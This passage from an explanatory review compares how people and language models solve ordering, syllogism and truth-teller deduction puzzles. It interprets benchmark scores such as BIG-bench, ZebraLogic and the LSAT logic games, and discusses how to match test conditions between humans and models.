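| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

The third row is the counterexample. If, for instance, Sally has a king, John a queen and Mary a jack, and nobody has an ace, both clues are true and the conclusion is false. The unclear meaning of "or else" affects only the top row, so the inference is invalid however the phrase is read.

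Richardson and colleagues explain the error with the erotetic theory of reasoning (from the Greek for "question"). On this theory, people treat the first clue as a question about which of two situations holds, Mary's ace with a king or John's queen with a jack, and the second clue as the answer. Sally's king matches the situation with Mary's ace, so they drop the other, even though Sally could have a king in that situation too. They can recover by asking whether John might still have the queen. Mental-model theory gives a similar explanation, in which people represent the queen and the jack in the second situation but don't consider that it could also include a king.

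People may also go wrong by judging whether a conclusion is likely when asked whether it follows. Richardson and colleagues include a simpler problem of the same form: she is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic; she is quiet; therefore, she is clever. Given that she is quiet, there are eight combinations of clever or not, tall or not, and athletic or not. Five of them fit the first clue if "or" allows both halves to be true, and she is clever in four of those five. If the eight combinations are equally likely to begin with, "clever" is right 80 per cent of the time, so the conclusion is probably true even though it doesn't follow. The same applies to the conclusion that D finished before B, which holds in nine of the ten apple orders.

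### Syllogisms and believable conclusions

A syllogism has two premises that link two groups through a third, using "all", "some", "no" or "some are not". Of the 64 possible combinations of premises, 27 have a valid conclusion about those two groups. Eisape and colleagues use data from an online experiment in which 139 people each responded to all 64, choosing from eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". People were right about half the time on the 27 with a valid conclusion. On the other 37, they were reluctant to choose "nothing follows", the correct answer.

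One of the hardest deductions has two simple-looking premises: no artists are bakers, and all bakers are chemists. The great majority of people conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, because the bakers are chemists but not artists. This assumes that there are some bakers, as the traditional logic of syllogisms does. Only 3 per cent of the responses were correct, while choosing at random among the nine options would be correct 11 per cent of the time.

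Word order probably contributes to this error. Eisape and colleagues note that when the premises run from artists to bakers and then from bakers to chemists, people tend to draw conclusions that run from artists to chemists. The only valid conclusion here runs from chemists to artists, so someone who looks only for statements that begin with artists will miss it.

The subject matter can mislead people as well. Many readers will accept the argument "All ducks can swim, and some birds can swim, so some birds are ducks" because they know that some birds are ducks. But the argument is invalid, since the same reasoning with sharks in place of ducks leads to the conclusion that some birds are sharks. The tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, rather than by whether it follows from the premises, is called belief bias.

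Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured belief bias in 1983 by asking people whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed from the premises. The table shows the percentage of each kind of conclusion that people accepted, averaged over three experiments.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89 | 56 |
| Invalid argument | 71 | 10 |

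People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Validity still raised acceptance, by 46 points when the conclusion was unbelievable but only 18 when it was believable. Mental-model theory's explanation is that people have little motive to look for a counterexample to a conclusion they already believe. Ordering puzzles about Ann and Bea mostly avoid this problem, because nobody has prior beliefs about their ages.

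### The selection task

Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, tests whether people look for counterexamples. Participants see four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7, and are told that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

Only a card with a D and a number other than 3 would break the rule. The D card might have the wrong number on the back, and the 7 card might have a D, so these are the two to turn. Turning the 3 card can't show that the rule is broken, because the rule allows any letter on its back. Cresswell and Speelman report that only about 10 per cent of the general population choose correctly. The most common mistake is to choose D and 3, as about 65 per cent of people did in Wason's original study. A widely held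 explanation is matching bias, a tendency to focus on the items the rule mentions.

People do much better with some familiar rules. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine checking whether drinkers were obeying a minimum age for beer. Most correctly chose to check the beer drinker's age and the under-age person's drink. This rule has the same logical form as the one about letters and numbers, so failure on the abstract version doesn't show that people can't reason about "if" at all.

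### Human scores on a benchmark and an exam

The classic experiments used only a few kinds of problem, often chosen because people get them wrong. Comparisons with language models more often cite human scores on larger puzzle sets. Two of these sets are widely used to test ordering and deduction, and the human scores on both need careful interpretation.

BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks for testing language models. Its Logical Deduction task consists of ordering puzzles, each with only one possible order. According to *FSLI* (2025), 300 of the puzzles have three items, 500 have five and 700 have seven. The task is also part of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult tasks. *Self-Discover* (2024) lists an average human score of 40 per cent on the task and a best human score of 89 per cent. The table below compares these with human scores on four other tasks in the selection.

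| Task | What the solver does | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal fallacies | judges whether an argument is valid | 91 | 100 |
| Web of lies | works out whether someone is telling the truth | 81 | 100 |
| Boolean expressions | evaluates a formula built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" | 79 | 100 |
| Logical Deduction | works out the order of several items | 40 | 89 |
| Multistep arithmetic | calculates the result of a long sum | 10 | 25 |

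*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the people who produced these scores as a team of relevant human experts, so they were not a sample of the public. Their average of 40 per cent is surprisingly low, since a patient person can solve these puzzles with pencil and paper. Even the best rater got only a quarter of the arithmetic problems right, though most educated adults could do such sums given enough time. The scores therefore probably depend on how much time and care people gave to the tasks, as well as on their ability.

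Part of the gap between Logical Deduction and the three tasks above it comes from guessing. Those tasks have two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. Logical Deduction has as many options as items, so a guess is right 33 per cent of the time with three items but 14 per cent with seven. *Self-Discover* lists the human scores beside results for the seven-item puzzles, but the human scores may cover all three sizes. An average of 40 would be a much weaker result on three-item puzzles than on seven-item ones.

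*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) explains that BIG-Bench Hard left out every task on which the best reported model had already beaten the average human rater. When the benchmark appeared, the average rater therefore at least matched the best reported model on all 23 tasks.

The exam is the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which people take to apply to law schools, mostly in the United States. Until August 2024 it included a section of logic games. *Lost in the Logic* (Malik, 2024) describes a typical section as four sets of rules with five or six questions on each. In one game, a cake has six layers: lemon, marzipan, orange, strawberry, raspberry and vanilla. The marzipan layer is immediately above the lemon, the orange is somewhere above the marzipan but below the strawberry, and the raspberry doesn't touch the strawberry.

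These rules allow 12 orders. Lemon and marzipan form a block, and the lemon-marzipan block, orange and strawberry have a fixed sequence. Raspberry and vanilla can go anywhere around them, which gives 20 orders, and the rule about raspberry excludes the eight in which it touches strawberry. Since several orders remain possible, the questions ask what could be true or must be true. Mental-model theory predicts the most trouble on problems of this kind, and the test-takers also had a time limit.

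*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) lists human scores on the LSAT logic games of 56 for the average test-taker and 91 for the top 1 per cent. The paper estimated these by rescaling overall LSAT scores to a maximum of 100, rather than measuring performance on the games, and it lists the same two numbers for the reading and argument sections. LSAT scores run from 120 to 180, so a rescaled score isn't necessarily the percentage of questions a person answered correctly. The test-takers had also chosen to apply to law school, and Malik notes that most of them spend months preparing. We can't tell from these numbers whether a model does better or worse than those people on logic games.

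### How much individuals differ

Average scores can hide large differences between people, some of which are associated with education. Cresswell and Speelman gave well-known reasoning problems, including the married-person problem and the selection task, to five groups with increasing mathematical training. The participants included 123 first-year students, 44 second-years and a group of academics in the mathematical sciences. In general, people with more training solved more of the problems. This doesn't prove that the training helped, because people who already reason well may be more likely to study mathematics.

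Training also doesn't improve every kind of deduction. Cresswell and Speelman describe an earlier study by Matthew Inglis and Adrian Simpson, in which 13 per cent of first-year mathematics students solved the selection task, compared with 4 per cent of arts students. The mathematics students were also less likely to give the wrong answer of D and 3. In later studies, mathematics students became better at rejecting invalid inferences from "if" statements. But one group of them, in England, also became less likely to accept the valid inference from "if D, then 3" and "not 3" to "not D".

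Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, use differences between people to examine four explanations for answers that psychologists mark as wrong: momentary lapses, limited mental capacity, psychologists applying the wrong standard of correctness, and people understanding the problem differently. People who did poorly on one problem tended to do poorly on others, which would be unlikely if lapses were the main cause, so Stanovich and West concluded that lapses play only a minor part. Limited capacity explained more of the errors on several tasks, particularly those that require people to set aside what they know about the subject.

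Short tests can make people look more different than they are. For the deduction benchmark *JustLogic* (2025), 18 people with varied educational backgrounds answered seven questions each. They averaged 73 per cent, and the best score was seven out of seven. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average, was 19.5 points. But if all 18 had a 73 per cent chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 17 points. Each person would have an 11 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.73 to the power of seven), so the chance of at least one perfect score among the 18 would be about 88 per cent.

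The LSAT is much longer, so luck affects its scores less. The 35-point gap between the average test-taker and the top 1 per cent must mostly reflect lasting differences between people, in preparation as well as ability.

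## How reliably language models solve ordering and deduction puzzles

The strongest language models of late 2026 prove research-level theorems, so they can almost certainly solve a puzzle that asks for the order of five apple eaters. A comparison with people depends on how reliably they solve such puzzles. Proving a theorem takes only one successful attempt, because a mathematician or a proof checker can verify the proof and discard the failures, whereas a success rate counts every attempt.

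### Scores from late 2026

*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists post puzzles for others to solve. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one the puzzle's author had accepted, and a language model judged whether differently worded answers agreed. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1 per cent. Kimi K3, an open model, solved 60.7 per cent at its default setting, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, solved 28.3 per cent.

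These figures cover much more than deduction, since the set includes riddles, ciphers and wordplay. On puzzles that the site's users had tagged "logical-deduction", the Claude models and Kimi K3 scored between 60 and 94 per cent. About 11 per cent of the site's puzzles carry that tag. If the sample has the same share, each of these scores is based on fewer than 30 puzzles, and a single puzzle changes it by more than three points. The puzzles are also meant to challenge enthusiasts, so most are probably much harder than the apple puzzle. Nearly every puzzle was solved by someone, but nobody recorded how many people tried and failed, so there is no human success rate to compare with the models' scores.

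Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the whole set a second time, which gave the study's most useful result for judging reliability. For 215 of the puzzles the prompt was exactly the same, and each model's total on those puzzles moved by at most 1.4 points. But 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right, so about one verdict in ten changed. Some of these changes may come from the judging model and not from the answers.

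GPT-6.1 Sol solved about 79 per cent of these puzzles. If it had a 79 per cent chance of solving each one, about a third of the verdicts would change between two runs (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.33), but only one in ten did. The model must therefore solve most of the puzzles either almost every time or almost never, with a smaller group where the result depends on chance.

### Ordering puzzles

*A Semantic Parsing Algorithm to Solve Linear Ordering Problems* (Alkhairy, Homer and O'Connor, 2025) describes a program that solved every puzzle in BIG-bench's Logical Deduction task, the ordering puzzles on which human raters averaged 40 per cent. In one example from the paper, there are three vehicles at a car show. The truck is the newest and the sedan is older than the convertible, so the convertible is the second-newest. The program uses rules of grammar to turn each sentence into logic. The paper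 lists a score of 67 per cent for GPT-4, a 2023 model without a thinking mode, but that score is far too old to indicate what a current model would do.

Alkhairy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on a puzzle with no solution. Of three desks, the red one is first, the blue one is last, and the green one can't be next to the red one. ChatGPT put the green desk in the middle, next to the red one. The researchers tried the puzzle on versions of ChatGPT from February 2024 and on GPT-4o a year later. A set with only solvable puzzles, like BIG-bench's, can't be used to find this kind of error.

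Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) ran more systematic experiments in *ReCogLab*. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles and lets the tester vary one feature at a time. They tested GPT-4o, two Gemini models and several smaller open models, none with a thinking mode.

One of the features was clue order. Nearly all the models did better when each clue shared an item with the one before than when the same clues came in random order. Even a chain of clues given in reverse was easier than a shuffled one. People have similar trouble when a description breaks into pieces that a later clue has to join. Xinyun Chen and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that the order of premises affects models' accuracy. Both findings come from an earlier generation of models. A model with a thinking mode can write the clues out in a convenient order before combining them, which should weaken the effect,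 but neither study tested this.

The models did better when the clues agreed with common knowledge ("whales are larger than minnows") than when they contradicted it ("minnows are larger than whales"), and puzzles about meaningless strings of characters fell in between. On the contradictory puzzles, some models did worse than a coin toss, which suggests they were answering from what they knew about animals. The pattern resembles belief bias in people. The models also struggled with indeterminate puzzles, and many answered "yes" too often when given the choice of "yes", "no" and "unknown".

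Liu and colleagues also varied the number of links between two items in a different task, which asked how many friendships separate two people. With ten people in the network, most of the models did well at any distance. In larger networks, they were reliable only up to about six links. C and E in the apple puzzle are four links apart. Adding irrelevant sentences also lowered accuracy, but much less than adding people did.

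In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested small models on 112 ordering questions from the LSAT's logic games before and after training. During training, a solver program checked the model's intermediate steps, and the model received a higher reward for steps that were valid and added something new. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, rose from 29 to 71 per cent.

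Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored only 6 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. The researchers limited its output to 8,192 tokens, so many runs probably ended without a usable answer. Part of the improvement to 70 per cent may therefore come from learning to finish in the required format.

### Logic grids and the number of arrangements

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 grid puzzles like the Zebra puzzle for *ZebraLogic*, to measure how language models' accuracy changes with puzzle size. Their program fills a grid at random, lists clues of several fixed types that are true of that grid, and removes them one at a time. After each removal, a solver checks that the original grid is still the only solution. The program stops when every remaining clue is necessary. The clues distinguish "directly left of" from "somewhere to the left of",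 which avoids the ambiguity in popular versions of the Zebra puzzle.

The puzzles have two to six houses and two to six categories, with 40 puzzles for each of the 25 sizes. A puzzle with N houses and M categories has (N!)^M possible grids, where N! is the number of ways to order N items. Three houses and four categories give 6⁴ = 1,296 grids, and six of each give about 10¹⁷. The original Zebra puzzle has 25 billion grids and would belong in the largest of the four groups below. The table shows the percentage of puzzles in which a model filled in every cell correctly.

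| Model | Released | Long reasoning trace | Under 1,000 grids | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | yes | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | no | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | no | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
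| GPT-4o | May 2024 | no | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The researchers ran o1 three times and took the best result, which slightly overstates its performance, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap between the models with and without long reasoning traces.

The number of grids is only a rough measure of difficulty, because a good chain of clues can settle a large puzzle without trial and error. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted conflicts, the points where a solver program reaches a contradiction and has to back up. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped growing in proportion. It averaged about 5,300 tokens per puzzle, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4o. Longer reasoning gives a model room to try an arrangement, find a contradiction and go back.

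*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on the public ZebraLogic leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7 per cent. o3-mini, a thinking model from January 2025, achieved it at its high setting. The leaderboard includes only models that someone has entered, so this score is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### A small model with a solver

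Skaisgiris and colleagues reached 97.9 per cent on the same 1,000 puzzles with Devstral Small 2, a model with only 24 billion parameters. The model translated each clue into a command for a solver program, which then solved the puzzle by searching for the grid.

The system also used the fact that every puzzle has exactly one solution. If the solver found no solution, the translated clues were too strict, and if it found several, they were too loose. In either case, the system asked the model to revise its translation. But a mistranslated clue can still leave exactly one solution, and the system then returns a wrong grid.

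So the 97.9 per cent measures how often the translation was good enough for the solver to find the right grid. The results by puzzle size fit this explanation. The system solved 97.5 per cent of the smallest puzzles and 96.5 per cent of the largest, whereas o1 alone fell from 97.2 to 42.5 per cent. A larger grid gives the model more clues to translate, but the solver does the search. The solver's benefit to Devstral is unknown because a parsing error left no score for the model on its own.

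The paper does give scores for other models without a solver, but one of them is easy to misread. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with no thinking mode solved 70.9 per cent of the puzzles, while the thinking version solved 35.5 per cent. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may have confused the model. A simpler explanation is that they limited these runs to 4,096 tokens, fewer than o1-preview wrote for an average puzzle, and a model that reaches the limit while still working gives no answer. The thinking version solved 92 per cent of the smallest puzzles and none in the two largest groups, as we would expect if the limit cut it off.

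### Truth-tellers and liars

In Knights and Knaves, another popular deduction puzzle, every person either always tells the truth or always lies. Suppose Ann says, "Bea is a liar," and Bea says, "We are both truth-tellers." There are four cases to check. A case is possible only if each truth-teller's statement is true and each liar's statement is false.

| Ann | Bea | "Bea is a liar" | "We are both truth-tellers" | Possible? |
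|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth-teller | truth-teller | false | true | no, Ann would be lying |
| truth-teller | liar | true | false | yes |
| liar | truth-teller | false | false | no, Bea would be lying |
| liar | liar | true | false | no, Ann would be telling the truth |

So Ann is the truth-teller and Bea is the liar. Each extra person doubles the number of cases, so eight people give 256 cases and eighteen give 262,144.

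Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, generated puzzles of this kind with two to eight people and required a model to identify everyone correctly. Apart from OpenAI's o1, no leading model at the time solved more than 70 per cent of the two-person puzzles or 11 per cent of the eight-person ones. Random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time with two people and 0.4 per cent with eight. o1 solved 86 per cent of the puzzles with eight people and 67 per cent with eighteen.

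The more recent scores from Ali and colleagues are averages over puzzles with two to eight people. Qwen3-8B solved 56 per cent before training and 93 per cent after. The other three models they trained, one with only 1.7 billion parameters, reached 85 to 89 per cent, so training can make even a small model fairly dependable on this kind of puzzle. The strongest models of 2026 may solve nearly all of these puzzles, but neither study tested them.

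Training can also produce a narrower skill than the score suggests. Xie and colleagues trained two models on these puzzles until they got nearly all of the easier training puzzles right. The models also improved on new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer people than those in training, so they had learned more than a list of answers. But they often failed when a single statement in a training puzzle was changed. They got almost nothing right when the two roles were swapped, so that a knight always lies, even though the text included the new definition and the logic was the same.

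Some runs don't produce an answer. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning model working on a puzzle with twelve people. The model began with valid steps and reached two scenarios, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. It then repeated the same sentence over and over, each time proposing to use the number of truth-tellers and ending with "I'm at a loss."

### Long formulas and trivial versions of famous puzzles

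*ZebraLogic* and the Knights and Knaves tests make puzzles harder by adding possibilities to search. The Google DeepMind study *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, from mid-2025, looked for tasks that get longer without requiring any new idea. In one, the model is given a logical formula built from "and", "or", "not" and similar words, and four ways of making its parts true or false. It has to choose the one that makes the whole formula true. o1 was always or almost always right on formulas nested up to four levels deep. Its accuracy fell to 73 to 80 per cent at eight levels and 35 to 43 per cent at twelve. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

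Small errors can add up to a decline like this. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never checks its work, it will complete ten steps correctly 90 per cent of the time, but a hundred steps only 37 per cent. The study also found models taking shortcuts, such as ruling out options by a quick inspection that works only on small formulas. The researchers describe their tasks as tedious but straightforward for people. However, they didn't test people, and a person working through a formula twelve levels deep would make mistakes too.

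For the second part of the study, the researchers took 97 well-known short puzzles and made each one trivial with a small change. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The problem is to determine whether they can all become the same color. They can't, because each meeting either leaves the difference between the numbers of any two colors unchanged or changes it by three. Two colors can disappear only if the difference between them reaches zero, which is impossible from the starting differences of 2, 2 and 4. The trivial version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them end up maroon.

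Every model did worse on the trivial versions. GPT-4o fell from 75 per cent on the originals to 20 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 94 to 63, and o3 from 88 to 74. The researchers also put 64 of the trivial puzzles into new settings to test whether familiar wording caused the drop, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans who change teams. The table gives success rates on those 64 puzzles, in per cent.

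| Model | Thinking | Original | Trivial | Trivial in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | yes | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | no | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models the researchers tested this way did better in the new setting, although the logic was the same. For o3 the difference was only about three puzzles, but chance is unlikely to explain why all nine did better. Remembering the original puzzle evidently hurt their performance, but it can't explain all the errors, since most of the models still missed at least a quarter of the puzzles in the new setting.

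The Riddle Riddle study, which used similarly altered riddles, gives mixed evidence on newer models. Without thinking mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Opus 4.6 still got about two thirds of the altered riddles wrong. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, so it remains to be tested whether those models still get trivial versions of famous puzzles wrong.

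### What "reliable" means

A model solves a puzzle reliably if it gives the correct answer in nearly every run, which is a much stricter requirement than finding the answer at least once. Lin and colleagues collected 128 answers from GPT-4o to each ZebraLogic puzzle. Among puzzles with between 1,000 and a million possible grids, at least one of the 128 answers was correct for 93 per cent, but a single answer was correct for only 20 per cent. Choosing the answer that agreed best with the others raised this to 32 per cent.

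A run that never reaches an answer should normally count as a failure, and leaving such runs out can change a ranking. Sharma and colleagues excluded runs that ended in an error from their scores, and warn that leaving out timeouts inflates the scores of slow models. Kimi K3 had 26 such runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. Counting all 26 as wrong would lower Kimi K3's score from 60.7 to about 54.5 per cent, putting it well behind GPT-5.6 Sol (60.0) instead of just ahead. If the connection caused the error, and not the model, the run should in fairness be repeated.

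A model is reliable on a family of puzzles, such as all ordering puzzles with five people, if it has a high success rate throughout the family. By that standard, o1 was not reliable on ZebraLogic. It scored 81 per cent overall but failed more than half of the largest puzzles. Whether a model counts as reliable also depends on which puzzles the family includes. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system that links two language models and was trained on computer-generated grid puzzles. It solved 93.2 per cent of new puzzles from the same generator but only 64.7 per cent of ZebraLogic's, which use a different format and different categories. A tester who saw only the first result might have called the system reliable on grid puzzles in general.

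Solving a reworded puzzle is a separate test from solving the original. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes failure on a task from success that breaks down under minor changes. Changing the instructions can also affect scores. When Ali and colleagues told the untrained Qwen3-1.7B to write formal logic alongside its ordinary sentences, its score on Knights and Knaves fell from 53 to 19 per cent, but the same kind of change raised its score on ZebraLogic from 11 to 32 per cent.

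Xie and colleagues measure this stability with a consistency ratio, the share of solved puzzles that a model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 puzzles and still solves 60 of them after the change, the ratio is two thirds. Even without rewording, the ratio would be below 100 per cent because answers vary from run to run. When Sharma and colleagues repeated identical prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the puzzles they had solved the first time. A loss of that size after rewording is therefore not evidence that the wording made a difference.

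## Giving models and people the same test

The average human rater scored 40 per cent on BIG-bench's ordering puzzles, and o1 solved 81 per cent of ZebraLogic's grids. We can't tell from these scores whether o1 is better than people, because the puzzles were different. Using the same puzzles for both removes that problem, but the conditions can still differ. Suppose a tester reads the apple puzzle aloud to a person once and gives a model the full text with thinking mode on. If only the model gets it right, the person may have forgotten a clue.

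### Performance and competence

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they compare adults with infants or other animals. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also control their hands poorly. When infants watched puppet shows, they looked longer at an object that floated in the air than at one that rested on something, as if the floating surprised them. They apparently had the competence (the underlying knowledge), but it didn't show in their performance with toys.

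The psychologist Chaz Firestone uses this example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* to argue that tests of machines should make similar allowances. Such allowances can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but this may be only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, so the vocal tract can't be the whole explanation.

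Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. In one example, an image-recognition program must choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why it gives a pattern of gray bars and swirls the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from similar labels, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

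A puzzle tester can do the same by capping the length of a model's reasoning trace or taking away people's paper. If the gap between models and people then closes, the difference in constraints probably caused it.

### Which side each mismatch favors

The table lists common mismatches. Each can also occur in reverse, in which case it favors the other side.

| Condition | Mismatch | Favors |
|---|---|---|
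| Instructions and examples | People practice first, but the model gets only the question | people |
| Rereading | The clues disappear before people see the question, but the model keeps them | the model |
| Time | People have a strict limit, but the model can finish its answer | the model |
| Paper and tools | People work in their heads, but the model writes out its steps or runs a program | the model |
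| Thinking mode | The tester turns it off, but people can think for as long as they like | people |
| Answer format | People have to produce an answer, but the model only has to favor the right option | the model |
| Payment | People earn the same for a guess as for careful work | the model |
| Attention checks and exclusions | The tester drops careless people but counts every run of the model | people |

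Andrew Lampinen showed in 2022 that instructions and examples can reverse a comparison between people and models. Earlier research had concluded that people handle sentences nested inside other sentences more reliably than language models do, but the people had received instructions and training and the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people had.

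Examples don't always help, though. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's score on the deduction benchmark *JustLogic* rose from 53.8 to 58.3 per cent, but the score of the small model Llama3-8B fell from 49.8 to 41.8. A tester who tries several prompts and reports only the best result also gives the model an advantage, unless people get several versions of the instructions too.

Time limits can turn a test of reasoning into a test of speed. The UK Biobank's reasoning test gives people two minutes for 13 questions, or about nine seconds each. A token limit can have a similar effect on a model, and probably did when the thinking version of Qwen3 scored far below the ordinary version on ZebraLogic.

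It is best to consider paper and thinking mode together, because a person without paper has to remember a partial order while reading the next clue, whereas a model with a reasoning trace can refer back to what it has written. The Riddle Riddle study gave people paper and unlimited time but ran no model in thinking mode, which favored the people. Since users can't turn thinking off on some current models, it is often easier to match conditions by giving people paper and plenty of time. If the model can also run a solver program, the test mainly measures how well the model translates the puzzle into a form the solver can use, as it did for Devstral on ZebraLogic.

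Hu and Frank (2024) report in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that answer format matters most for weaker models. In one of their problems, a coat and a chair cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. They tested open models both by letting each model write an answer and by checking whether it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Suppose a model gives "$1.50" a probability of 20 per cent and "$3" 15 per cent, with the rest spread over other answers. It would pass the second test, but an answer sampled from it would be wrong four times out of five.

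Hu and Frank found that models did better at comparing two options than at the more demanding task of writing an answer, and that the gap was largest for models that were small or had little training. Written answers can therefore understate a weak model's ability. But a model that chooses at random between two options has a 50 per cent chance of being right, so for a fair comparison people should choose between the same two options. In another study, models did better at writing answers than at choosing between them, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately tempting.

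Excluding people can raise the human score. Suppose 90 people answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and ten others guess at random. The average is 86 per cent with the guessers and 90 per cent without them. Dropping them is reasonable if the tester wants to know how well people do when they try, but the tester should identify them using separate check questions, not their scores. Otherwise the tester is just removing people who did badly. The tester should also report how many people were dropped and any model runs that were discarded or repeated.

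In *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2024) recommends testing people and models under the same conditions by default. Researchers should justify any difference and report it with their results. She also advises them to test people on the exact wording the models received, and to record the date of the test, because a company may change its model without notice. Similar advice exists for machine learning more broadly, such as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022).

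### A dispute over rereading

Two groups of researchers gave people the same 40 short questions under different conditions and reached opposite conclusions about people and models. The original study, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023), used sentences such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary." The reader had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy (she did). Each item names three or five people, uses common verbs and contains no negation. The answer key has "yes" for half the items and "no" for the other half.

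Dentella and colleagues recruited 400 native English speakers online. Each person answered 20 of the 40 questions three times, with the text and the question on the same screen. Seven models answered all 40, three times in one word and three times at any length. People were right about 90 per cent of the time. The models as a group did no better than chance, although ChatGPT-4 reached 83 per cent, and Llama 2 and Falcon each reached 66. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

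In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suspected that people had done so well because they could look back at the text. They gave the same items to 120 people. Half saw the text and question together, and half saw the question only after the text had disappeared. The published version of the study, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also tested GPT-5. The table combines the results, using the one-word answers for GPT-4 and Falcon.

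| Who answered | Could they look back at the text? | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | yes | 100 |
| People in the original study | yes | 90 |
| People in the new study | yes | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 81 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | yes | 76 |
| People in the new study | no | 73.0 |

People did better than GPT-4 and Falcon when they could reread, and worse than both when they couldn't. The 12-point difference between the two groups of people shows that rereading matters. Falcon's three-point lead over the people who couldn't reread is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to about one item out of 40. That lead also depends on the answer format. Falcon's score of 66 per cent in the original study is an average of its one-word and longer answers, and would put Falcon behind even the people who couldn't reread.

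Rakshit and colleagues argue that the condition without rereading is the better test of comprehension. People usually hear language only once, and they reread mostly when they haven't understood. If the text stays on the screen, they can treat the item as a puzzle and search for the answer. Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge that models always have access to the whole text, so letting people reread matches the models' situation more closely.

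When the text stays on the screen, the test measures whether people can work out who did what to whom. If the text is removed before the question appears, people also have to remember up to five names and what each person did, without knowing what they will be asked. People can normally see a logic puzzle while they solve it, so keeping the text on the screen is better for comparing puzzle-solvers. In that design, people beat all seven original models, but o1-mini and GPT-5 beat people.

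The groups also disagree about attention checks. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that people scored higher in the original study partly because it counted easy check questions, such as whether a red door is red. Dentella and colleagues say they left these out. Counting them would have made little difference. If the checks were 5 per cent of the questions and everyone got them right, removing them would lower the human score from 90 to about 89.5 per cent, still more than four points above the new study's 85.2. People in the original study may have scored higher because they saw each question three times, while those in the new study saw each question only once.

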